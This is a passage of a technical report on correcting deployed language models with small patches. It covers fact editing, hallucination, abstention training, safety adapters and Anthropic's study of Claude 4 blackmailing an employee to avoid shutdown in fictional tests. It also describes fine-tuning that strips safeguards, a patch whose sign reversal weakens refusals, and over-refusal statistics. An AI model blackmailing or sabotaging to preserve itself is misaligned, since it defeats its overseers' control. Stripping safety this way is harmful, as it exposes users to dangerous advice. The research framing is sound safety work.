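| Where was the chief executive of Halden Foods born? | Reyes's birthplace | 35% |
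| Which company does Omar Reyes run? | Halden Foods | 29% |

The figure for the company's location is the most worrying, because the edit should not have changed that answer. The unedited model answered these questions correctly, but after an edit to a different fact about the same subject, it got about six in ten wrong. The usual locality score doesn't detect this damage because it is based on questions about other subjects.

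Across the models and editing methods tested, average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66%. With MEMIT, accuracy on logical consequences was 58% for randomly chosen subjects but 7% for popular ones, perhaps because a popular subject has more facts attached to it. When ROME, MEMIT's predecessor, failed on a seven-billion-weight LLaMA model, the model still gave the old answer about a fifth of the time. In 45% of the failures it said something like "unknown", and in the rest it gave another wrong answer or unrelated text.

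Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. Cohen and colleagues began the input with "Imagine that" and the edited fact, and on LLaMA this beat ROME by 29 percentage points on average. GPT-3, whose weights they could not edit, scored between 78% and 90% this way. These models are old, and ROME's results improved with model size, so the exact figures are out of date. Research on the problem continues. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) examined whether an edit carries over to a related fact more reliably when training on either fact would change the weights in similar directions. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) also studies these ripple effects.

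The training examples for talvoxine should cover the consequences of the dose limit as well as the limit itself. A LoRA patch trained on "the maximum is 40 mg" may still leave the assistant telling nurses that a patient can take twenty 20 mg tablets. If a fact has too many consequences to list, the system prompt or a retrieved document is probably a better place for it.

### Adding facts the model never learned

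An edit of this kind replaces one association with another. If the model lacks a fact, there may be no association to replace, so the usual approach is to fine-tune it on questions and answers. Researchers had long suspected that this teaches a model to make things up, because it rewards answers that the model's own knowledge doesn't support.

Gekhman and colleagues tested the suspicion with 12 types of questions, such as where a place is or who founded a company. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions were about other facts, so a fall in accuracy meant the model had become worse at using the knowledge it already had.

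The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and learning them did more damage to its other answers. After 50 passes through a training set of only unknown facts, it answered 25.8% of the test questions correctly, compared with 43.2% when the training set consisted of facts it had sometimes got right beforehand. The difference was largest on test facts that the original model had always answered correctly, where accuracy was 55.8% after training on unknown facts and 97.5% after training on the partly known ones.

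A simple equation fitted the results well:

Accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of training examples that cover known facts and that the model has learned to answer, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half the examples are known and half unknown, the equation predicts 40.6% accuracy when the model has learned only the known half and 36.4% when it has learned both. The harm also spread to seven types of question absent from training. For example, learning the locations of unfamiliar places made the model worse at naming a company's founder.

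Stopping early prevented most of the harm. After five to ten passes, when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, the unknown examples had almost no effect on other answers, but the model had learned only a small fraction of those examples. Stopping early is therefore a good remedy when a developer wants to teach a style of answering and the data happens to include some unfamiliar facts, but it is of little use for teaching new facts.

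Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, tested something closer to a patch. They trained rank-1 LoRA adapters on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with between 1 and 3,000 facts the model did not have, then asked the patched model 21,036 questions. The adapters learned nearly all the new facts, including 98% of the set of 3,000, so lack of capacity was not the obstacle. The table shows what else changed. A well-known fact is one the unpatched model got right with all ten versions of the prompt, and it counts as lost if the patched model got it wrong with all ten.

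| New facts in the patch | Questions the model declined to answer | Well-known facts lost, out of 2,732 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unpatched) | 3,189 | – |
| 1 | 758 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 409 |
| 50 | 0 | 392 |
| 100 | 1 | 314 |
| 500, with 500 known facts added | 1 | 802 |

A patch with a single fact left other facts almost unchanged, which is encouraging for the talvoxine case. But it also removed three-quarters of the model's refusals, and a patch with ten facts removed all of them. Before patching, the model had refused 15% of the questions, saying that it could not find or verify the information. Every training example was a short, direct answer, so the adapter probably learned to answer every question directly.

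Teaching the model ten new facts did more harm than teaching it fifty or a hundred. With so few examples, the model began to repeat certain answers, such as Alençon, a town in France, which it gave 9,393 times in about 210,000 answers. Adding one known fact for each of the ten new ones raised the number of facts the model lost from 409 to 709, although it reduced the damage on a broader count that included partial losses. Adding ten known facts or ten rephrasings for each new fact lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

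Pletenev and colleagues do not describe using a drift penalty. A patch trained with one might do much better, particularly if the unrelated prompts included questions that the base model declines to answer. Most of their results come from one model, but a smaller test on Mistral 7B showed a similar decline in quality as the number of new facts grew.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews two explanations that later studies offer for the harm. The first is that training on a new answer makes its words more probable even in irrelevant contexts, as happened with Alençon. The second is that when a fine-tuned model can't answer a question, it copies how its training examples responded to unfamiliar questions, so it answers confidently if they did. This second explanation suggests that the harm could be prevented by training on examples that respond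 to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know".

### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that we should expect ordinary training and testing to produce models that guess. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the researchers expect a model fresh from its initial training to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

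Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that one gives partial credit for "I don't know" and nine give none. A developer who compares versions of a patch by their scores on such a test will tend to pick the one that guesses most.

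Their proposed rule states a confidence threshold t in the question and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a mistake costs nine points. A model that is 80% sure would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it should abstain.

The argument explains why guessing persists, but not every false answer. The assistant gives talvoxine's dose as 400 mg 73% of the time, so with a threshold of 0.7 it might reasonably treat that answer as good enough. Abstention helps when the model is unsure, but fixing a confident error requires correcting the fact.

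Language models do not have to guess when they don't know an answer, and some current ones rarely do. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software, defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among responses that were not correct. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon had 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68%, but its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) was 46, which implies that it got about 22% wrong and had a hallucination rate of about 69%.

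By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% of questions correctly and 5% incorrectly. Per hundred questions, Fable 5.1 gave about nine more correct answers than Carbon, but also 17 more false ones. A quiz player would prefer Fable, but a hospital without a retrieval system would probably prefer Carbon because it gives fewer false answers.

Users can't rely on a model's tone to spot its guesses. In tests reported in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged on 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The wording separated right from wrong answers only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

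### Training a model to abstain

The simplest method is to relabel the training data. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which the model already knew half the facts and replaced the answers to the unknown half with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model attempted rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, and further training no longer reduced it.

However, the model now answered only 58.7% of the questions. Out of every hundred, it had previously got 43 right and 57 wrong. After relabelling, it got about 36 right and 22 wrong, and declined 41. Most of the refusals replaced errors, but there was also a net loss of about seven correct answers. Declining questions the model could have answered is the usual failure of abstention training. For the hospital, a refusal to answer a question about a common painkiller is a regression, though it is safer than a false dose.

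Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses instead of showing it examples, can fail more completely. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave one point for solving a mathematics problem and nothing for an error. When abstaining earned 0.4 points, a small Qwen3 model ended up abstaining on every training problem.

A model that solves 20% of the problems averages 0.2 points per problem by trying and 0.4 by abstaining, so training pushes it towards abstaining everywhere before it has learned which problems it can solve. The algorithm learns by comparing different responses to the same problem. Once nearly all the responses are abstentions, it has almost nothing to compare, and the model stays stuck abstaining.

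Arora and colleagues replaced the average reward with a different objective:

(1 − c) · log P(success) + c · log(1 − P(error))

As the probability of success approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the objective keeps pushing the model to solve problems. With this objective, the same Qwen3 model finished training with 21% of problems solved and 58% declined. A larger Qwen3 model, with four billion weights, was given problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. When instructed to be careful, it had an error rate of 8.9%, compared with 79.1% in the setting that rewarded only success, and the share of problems it solved was only 3.1 percentage points lower. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports a similar result for a three-billion-weight model, which learned to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was missing while still performing strongly on answerable ones.

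### Whether the gains carry over to other questions

None of those results settles what a small patch can do. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) ran the most useful test in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* They trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on Qwen3-14B with trivia questions from TriviaQA. They tested the adapters on new TriviaQA questions and on NQ-Open, a collection they had not used in training. The scoring rule was the one Kalai and colleagues proposed, apart from a constant factor, with thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

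They trained some adapters on 504 questions, using reinforcement learning to change the model's own answers. They trained others on 2,000 questions to act as a selector, which estimated whether each answer was right and withheld the doubtful ones, but didn't change any. For comparison, they built a filter without an adapter, which asked the unpatched model whether its answer was true. The figures below are calculated from their published rates and averaged over both thresholds.

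| Out of 100 questions | TriviaQA: right | TriviaQA: wrong | NQ-Open: right | NQ-Open: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched, told the threshold | 45 | 34 | 15 | 42 |
| Best reinforcement learning adapter | 22 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Filter without an adapter | 16 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Selector adapter | 26 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Both adapters removed most of the false answers on both collections, so in that sense the gain held outside the training data, but they also removed many correct answers. On NQ-Open, the selector withheld nearly every answer, and 43% of those it let through were wrong. It scored below zero there, whereas a system that never answered would have scored zero. Results for the reinforcement learning adapters varied considerably between training runs, and none of the differences between the versions was statistically reliable.

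Automatic marking makes these results look somewhat worse than they are. When a person reviewed 150 of the responses with help from ChatGPT, 40 that the software had marked wrong were right. Correcting those marks brought the selector's score on NQ-Open closer to zero, but did not show that using the selector was better than answering no questions at all. Both collections consist of short general-knowledge questions, so moving from trivia to drug doses could be a harder test.

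Some of the caution that Arora and colleagues trained into their model with mathematics did carry over to other subjects. They tested it on AbstentionBench, which contains unanswerable questions from fields including medicine and history, using a score that penalises both missed and unnecessary abstentions. The model scored 0.472 with a fairly optimistic instruction and 0.677 with the most cautious one. Qwen's own instruction-tuned model of the same size scored 0.590. Arora and colleagues do not present this as an adapter study, so a patch might achieve less. The result is still good, because the test is hard. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that even leading models did poorly on these questions and that larger models were hardly better than small ones.

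Some adapters have made a model more cautious as a side effect. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes LoRA adapters trained to detect invented names and other details in the text of Llama-3.3-70B. With one of them active, the model still named the wrong referee for a match, but added that it could not confirm the answer. The paper gives a few such examples but does not measure how often this happens. *AutoRAG-LoRA* (2025) proposes switching on a corrective adapter only when a detector predicts a hallucination, which would limit how many good answers the adapter could spoil.

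Models may also easily lose the ability to abstain. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that models trained to abstain in one domain often fail to do so in others, and that further fine-tuning can erode the ability. The single-fact adapter that removed three-quarters of Llama's refusals is an example of this erosion. If the hospital's developer first trains the assistant to admit ignorance and then patches the talvoxine dose, the training data for the second patch should include questions the assistant must still decline to answer.

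## Can a patch correct harmful advice?

Further training can greatly reduce how often a model gives harmful advice, and small adapters have had some of the same effect on open models. The usual side effect is that the model also refuses more harmless requests, and developers of safety patches often do not measure this increase.

Harmful advice is harder to define than a wrong dose, which has a correct value to replace it. Suppose a patient tells the hospital's assistant, "I've stopped taking my tablets because the nurses are poisoning me." Someone has to decide what a good reply would be before anyone can train the model to give it.

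### OpenAI's update of October 2025

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, to improve its replies to users who show signs of psychosis or mania, may harm themselves, or have become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company wrote detailed guides to the behaviour it did and did not want in each type of conversation. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating replies from different models.

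In one sample conversation, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model takes the fear seriously but says that no aircraft can do this, then suggests ways to calm down and people to call. Clinicians agreed on whether a reply was good 71 to 77% of the time, so even a perfect patch would produce replies that some clinicians rejected.

OpenAI used automated graders to compare the October model with the 15 August version on more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each topic, chosen because they were likely to produce bad replies. Clinicians also rated about 1,800 replies to difficult conversations, but OpenAI used these ratings to compare the October model with GPT-4o, an older model.

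| Deliberately hard tests | August model, acceptable replies | October model, acceptable replies | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The clinicians' ratings are probably a better check than the automated scores, because OpenAI used the same guides to teach the model and to track its progress. The ratings show a substantial improvement, but they don't show that failures nearly disappeared, as the automated scores suggest for two of the topics.

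OpenAI estimates that in real traffic, undesired replies fell by 65% in conversations about psychosis and similar problems, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. It also estimates a 65% drop for self-harm, but that figure includes the effect of other safeguards introduced around the same time. The company did not publish how often bad replies occurred before or after the update, so outsiders cannot work out how many remain. The number of people affected could be large even if bad replies are rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* put this at 1.2 million people, based on about 800 million weekly users.

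OpenAI said that it "post-train[s]" the model, meaning it trains the model further after the initial training on text, and that it updates "product interventions". It did not describe the update as an adapter, and the update may have changed every weight. The update therefore shows that developers can correct harmful advice in a deployed model, but not that a small patch is enough.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) provides a rough check for side effects. Scores improved in 12 of 13 categories of disallowed content, including several that have little to do with mental health. This suggests the change was much broader than a patch for one fault. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%. Both differences are small enough to be partly due to chance.

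The addendum does not test for excessive refusal, although OpenAI knew that caution has drawbacks. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) quotes chief executive Sam Altman as saying that restrictions OpenAI had introduced out of concern for mental health made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable" for many users without mental health problems.

### Whether the correction lasted

A patch's gains also have to last through later changes to the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (12 November 2025) shows that the next version lost some of them. On the hard tests, the mental health score fell from 94.4% to 88.3% and the emotional reliance score from 98.6% to 94.5%, though both were still far above the August model's scores. Early measurements on real traffic suggested a slight improvement for mental health and a slight decline for emotional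 reliance, but neither change was statistically reliable.

The same document shows that correcting one model does not correct related ones. GPT-5 Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 46.6% on the mental health test, while the updated Instant model scored 94.4%. OpenAI partly addressed this by sending sensitive conversations that began with other models to safer ones.

These scores are hard for outsiders to interpret. Software developer Simon Willison complained that OpenAI gave almost no detail about what the tests contained. The August model's emotional reliance score also changed, from 50.7% in the October document to 68.8% in the November one. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might evolve, so it is safest to compare scores only within one document.

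Independent evidence is limited. eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* reports continuing failures but does not identify the exact model version. In The Guardian's *Has OpenAI really made ChatGPT better for users with mental health problems?*, Stanford researcher Nick Haber argues that chatbots are too flexible for anyone to be sure they will follow an update.

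Some of the safety that users see also comes from outside the model. Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, sent each of 30 questions about suicide to five companies' models 100 times through the public website and 100 times through the programming interface that other businesses use. For the questions that clinicians considered most dangerous, the models gave a direct answer 4.6% of the time on the websites and 24.8% of the time through the programming interface. The models tested through the programming interface had no system prompt, so a business that adds a careful one might do better. Still, a hospital assistant built on a programming interface may be less safe than the company's own app.

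### A separate safety component

Developers usually make a model safer by training it or by adding a filter. Training affects the model's behaviour on every input. A filter is easier to update, but a good one may be as large as the model and double the computation.

Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, designed a compromise. Their adapters are small networks that run alongside the base model and read its internal vectors, but never alter them. One adapter produces its own scores for the next token, and the software mixes these with the base model's scores:

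p = softmax(λ · z_base + (1 − λ) · z_adapter)

Here z_base and z_adapter are the two lists of scores, and λ is the weight on the base model's scores. Suppose the choice is between the first word of a harmful answer and the first word of a refusal. The base model gives them scores of 3 and 1, and the adapter gives them 0 and 4. The probability of the refusal is 12% with λ at 1, when only the base model's scores count. It is 73% with λ at 0.5, and 98% with λ at 0. An operator can change λ at any time without retraining.

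A second adapter classifies each request as safe or unsafe. The software uses the base model alone for safe requests and adds the safety adapter for unsafe ones. Krishna and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B, a model without explicit safety training. They tried both a scaled-down network and a copy of the model's last two layers, which they trained to be safer, as the safety adapter. For comparison, they trained an ordinary LoRA adapter that was always active.

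| Zephyr-7B | Conversation (MT-Bench) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Harmfulness (StrongREJECT, lower is safer) | Safety on JailbreakBench | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | 7.07 | 51.2% | 0.58 | 15% | – |
| LoRA adapter | 6.37 | 46.0% | 0.04 | 66% | none |
| Small network with classifier | 6.89 | 48.7% | 0.04 | 74% | under 2% |
| Copied layers with classifier | 7.07 | 50.2% | 0.11 | 55% | under 8% |

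The small network matched or beat LoRA on safety and lost less than half as much on the two tests of general ability. However, it writes poorly without the base model, and StrongREJECT gives a low score to any useless reply to a harmful request, so some of the network's apparent safety may come from bad writing. This problem affects the copied layers less because they start out identical to the base model's own.

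None of the four tests measures how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, but the MMLU scores offer indirect evidence. The base model's scores don't change when the classifier considers a question safe, so a fall of 2.5 percentage points means the classifier flagged at least 2.5% of ordinary exam questions as unsafe.

Krishna and colleagues combined at most two adapters, the classifier and the safety adapter, which have different jobs. They left combining several safety adapters to future research.

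### Safeguards lost when customers fine-tune a model

A model that is safe when its developer releases it can become less safe when a customer fine-tunes it. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents. They tested the model before and after on 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. The share of its replies that GPT-4 gave the worst possible rating for harm rose from 1.8% to 88.8%.

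Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the rate. After a single pass through Alpaca, a popular set of ordinary instructions and answers, it rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Adding examples of refusals to the training data only partly helped. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was 19.7% with 500 such examples and 22.1% with 1,000.

Newer models still have this problem. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on school mathematics substantially weakened the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than training on harmful data did. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) cites cases in which about 100 harmless examples were enough to cause most of the damage to safety. It argues that fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that directs harmful requests towards a refusal, which would also explain why safety is often easy to restore.

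This matters for the patches in this report because most are made by fine-tuning. A patch that corrects the dose an assistant gives for talvoxine could also make it more willing to explain how to misuse the drug, and questions about the correct dose would not reveal this.

### SafeGene

A company could repeat its safety training after each round of fine-tuning, but that is expensive if it has many customers or updates its models often. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) train one safety adapter for each original model and reuse it on every fine-tuned version.

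The method starts with a safe model and a copy whose safety has been slightly damaged on purpose. It attaches a LoRA adapter to each layer of the copy and trains the adapters so that the copy responds to harmful requests as the safe model does. The loss includes a term for harmless requests, to protect the model's general abilities. The method then compares how strongly each layer responds to harmful and harmless text, and keeps only the adapters in layers that respond relatively more strongly to harmful text. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, keeping the adapters in 70% of the layers worked best.

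To repair a customer's version, they add the stored adapters to its weights:

W′ₗ = Wₗ + αₗBₗAₗ

The adapter's matrices for layer l, Bₗ and Aₗ, stay fixed. Training adjusts only one number per layer, αₗ, which sets the adapter's strength there. Each αₗ starts at 1, and a penalty discourages it from moving far. A model with 32 layers therefore has at most 32 numbers to train, using a few safety examples from the customer's field.

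Wang and colleagues tested SafeGene on five models, each fine-tuned separately for four tasks such as sorting news stories. On average, the original models gave harmful answers to 32.2% of the test requests. Fine-tuning raised this to 39.9%, and SafeGene lowered it to 28.4%. Accuracy on the customers' tasks stayed at 90.1% after the repair. The reduction in harmful answers ranged from 21.5 percentage points for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 4.4 for Llama-3-8B. Most of the reduction came from the stored adapter. On Qwen2.5-7B, adjusting the strengths for each task reduced harmful answers by only 1.0 to 1.6 points more than leaving them at 1.

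SafeGene reduced harmful answers according to both automated judges, but the measured rates depend heavily on which judge is used. The main judge rated about 43% of answers from the fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B as harmful. In a sample from the same tests, a second judge, Qwen3.5-Flash, rated only 80 of 2,400 answers (3.3%) as harmful before the repair and 11 after it.

Accuracy at sorting news stories is weak evidence of whether a model has started to refuse reasonable questions. Wang and colleagues did not test for such refusals and acknowledge that this needs further checks.

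### Safety Direction Adapter

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, avoid training altogether. They run the original safe model on about 4,000 harmful prompts and 2,000 harmless ones, and record the vectors inside each layer just before the model begins its reply. They subtract the average vector for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction v for each layer. The patch then changes selected weight matrices by

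ΔW = λ v(vᵀW)

For an input vector x, the product vᵀWx measures how far the matrix's output points along v, and the patch adds λ times that amount in the same direction. For the smaller models λ was 0.2, so if the output measures 5 along v, the patch adds 1. The change has rank one, so an operator can load and remove it like any other LoRA adapter. For models with one or two billion weights, finding the directions takes one or two minutes on one older GPU. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes a similar method that also writes the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned weights.

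The method's simplicity is also a risk, since anyone can weaken refusals by reversing the sign of the patch. Han and Takahashi recommend controlling access to such patch files.

Unlike Wang and colleagues, Han and Takahashi tested versions that other people had published, some of them deliberately unsafe. They also measured excessive refusal. The table shows their safety and refusal scores as failure rates, so lower is better. Each figure is an average over several test sets. Most of the harmless requests sound dangerous.

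| Original model | Harmful requests answered: original | Fine-tuned | Patched | Harmless requests refused: original | Fine-tuned | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44% | 49% | 41% | 73% | 70% | 72% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36% | 35% | 32% | 54% | 74% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 34% | 33% | 65% | 69% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 45% | 47% | 42% | 55% | 59% | 67% |

The patch reduced harmful answers in all four model families, but it also increased refusals of harmless requests. For the largest model, harmful answers fell by 5.6 percentage points, while refusals of harmless requests rose by 7.6. Fine-tuning had not always made the models less safe. The fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B were about as safe as the original on average, and their main fault was refusing far more harmless requests, so a patch that strengthens refusal is the wrong remedy for them.

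A stronger version of the patch set λ to 1 and used one direction for the whole model. On the Qwen3-1.7B versions, it improved the score for resisting cyber misuse by 26.8 points, but the models then refused about 95% of the harmless requests. The choice of prompts also matters. When Han and Takahashi replaced their harmless prompts with ordinary instructions from Alpaca, two of the badly affected models refused less often than they had without the patch. In one of them, the safety gain shrank from 4.6 points to 1.6.

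Differences of a few points may be unreliable, because all three automated judges agreed on only 22.4% of the replies. Using one judge's ratings instead of the majority's could turn a measured safety gain into a loss. The prompts used to find the directions came from the same collections as the test prompts, so the patch may work less well on unfamiliar kinds of request.

Han and Takahashi compared the patch with two earlier methods on the Llama-3.2-1B versions. SafetyLock, which adds a safety direction to the model's internal vectors while it runs, increased refusals of harmless requests by 13.8 points. RESTA, which adds a full-sized change to the weights, reduced harmful answers less than the patch did (5.9 points compared with 8.5). But it also reduced refusals of harmless requests by 1.6 points, so it might be the better choice for a hospital.

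### The cost of refusing harmless requests

Safer models also tend to refuse more harmless requests. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.89 between safety and excessive refusal across 32 models. Reasoning models have the same problem. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compares two existing safety training methods. One gave little protection against harmful requests, and the other often made the model refuse many more harmless ones.

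Refusal rates of 60 or 70% come from questions that researchers chose because they sound dangerous. Rates are much lower in ordinary use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports refusal rates of 2.3% to 4.3% for three open models on 100,000 prompts from real users, and some of those refusals may have been appropriate.

Even a small increase in wrong refusals can matter, because harmless requests are far more common than harmful ones. Suppose the hospital's assistant receives 10,000 requests a day, of which ten are dangerous. A patch that lowers its rate of harmful answers to those ten from 50% to 10% prevents four harmful answers a day. If the patch also makes the assistant refuse an additional 1% of harmless requests, it adds about 100 wrong refusals a day. The patch may still be worthwhile, since one harmful answer could lead to a death, but someone has to weigh the harmful answers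 it prevents against the wrong refusals it adds.

A model that refuses questions because they contain alarming words is also especially unsuitable for a hospital. A doctor treating an overdose needs to know how much talvoxine is lethal, and a refusal could delay treatment. The developer should include such questions among the prompts whose answers must not change, in both the drift penalty and the held-out test.

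### Long conversations and other languages

A patch trained on single questions may fail after fifty messages, when a distressed user and the model have built a shared story. OpenAI tested long, difficult conversations separately and estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in them. It did not publish results by language for the October update, although the clinicians in its network had practised in 60 countries.

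There is less evidence for the adapters. Wang and colleagues tested SafeGene only on single text requests, and say that longer attacks and other languages need further study. Han and Takahashi used fixed prompts, so their results do not cover attackers who keep rewording a prompt until it works. Han and Takahashi also cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning can break a model's safety in other languages. The hospital's developer therefore has to test the patched assistant in every language patients use, in conversations as long as real ones.

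## Does a patch remove the cause or only the reported symptom?

A patch can remove the cause of a fault or only the reported symptom, and testing it on cases like the reported one can't show which it did. When Anthropic trained a model on thousands of examples that resembled its own test of misbehaviour, the model's test score improved but its results on a broader audit did not. Training that also taught the reasons for good behaviour generalised much better.

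In practice, a patch has removed the cause of a fault if the fault also disappears in situations that share that cause but look unlike the training examples. The talvoxine dose error may come from one wrong association, and the other situations are mostly the follow-up questions that expose ripple effects. Dishonest or harmful behaviour can have a much broader cause than a single association.

### Anthropic's fictional dilemmas

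*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studies a fault that Anthropic found in its Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios where the model worked as an agent with access to a company's email, it sometimes blackmailed an employee to prevent its own shutdown. In one version, the model has the goal of serving American interests. It learns from the emails that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe it, with the chief executive's approval, and that Kyle is having an affair. The model shows the fault if it threatens to reveal the affair instead of accepting the decision. Two related tests gave the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

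The researchers blame a gap in Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which consisted of ordinary chats where the model had no tools such as email. They argue that in an unfamiliar setting, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Training on 14 million tokens of invented stories about well-behaved AIs also lowered the rate of misbehaviour significantly, although the stories did not target blackmail or the other tests.

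### Training on good conduct and on the reasons for it

Kutasov and colleagues first used Claude to write tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the test, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts from these scenarios in which the AI had resisted the temptation. Averaged over the three tests, misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

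Next, the researchers improved the responses. They had the model write them with an extra instruction in the system prompt, for example to oppose deception and leave final decisions to people, then deleted the instruction before training. The AI still behaved well in every example, but it now explained its ethical reasoning more often. In one response, an AI that could alter unfair performance figures reasons that this would be falsifying records and decides to object through the proper channels. Training on the best set of such responses cut misbehaviour to about 3%, and a larger set cut it to about 1%.

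The most efficient training set consisted of examples in which a user, rather than the AI, faces a dilemma and asks for advice. In one, a user who runs cybersecurity for a power grid wants to let automatic defences cut off more of the network without human approval. The AI declines to name a new limit because the grid's managers should set it, and instead suggests ways to speed up approval.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
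|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Test-like cases, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like cases, good conduct with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The subject of the examples alone did little to reduce misbehaviour. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, only slightly lower than with no extra training.

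The advice examples are also closer to the test than they first appear. Claude wrote them after reading a summary of the behaviour that worried the researchers, which was that the model would take extreme action to advance its own interests. The examples address the same failing as the test in a different form, so a developer who wants to copy the method first has to identify that failing.

### The separate audit

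Kutasov and colleagues also tested these models with an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a broader range of misbehaviour. Training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour on this assessment. The model trained on advice had the best overall score, ahead of the models trained on the small and large sets of test-like cases.

A released model shows the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the test-like cases, and its blackmail rate was near zero. In situations very different from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kind of safety training. The two models also differ in other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

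A patch could probably hold a correction of this size. By the estimates that Thinking Machines Lab uses, three million tokens would fill less than a fifth of the rank-16 adapter described earlier. However, Kutasov and colleagues do not describe using adapters, and all their models were versions of Claude. Some of their other methods are too large for a patch. For example, they lowered the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25% by training on more than 300 million tokens of documents about the constitution, which is closer to retraining.

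### Why a better test score can be worse than none

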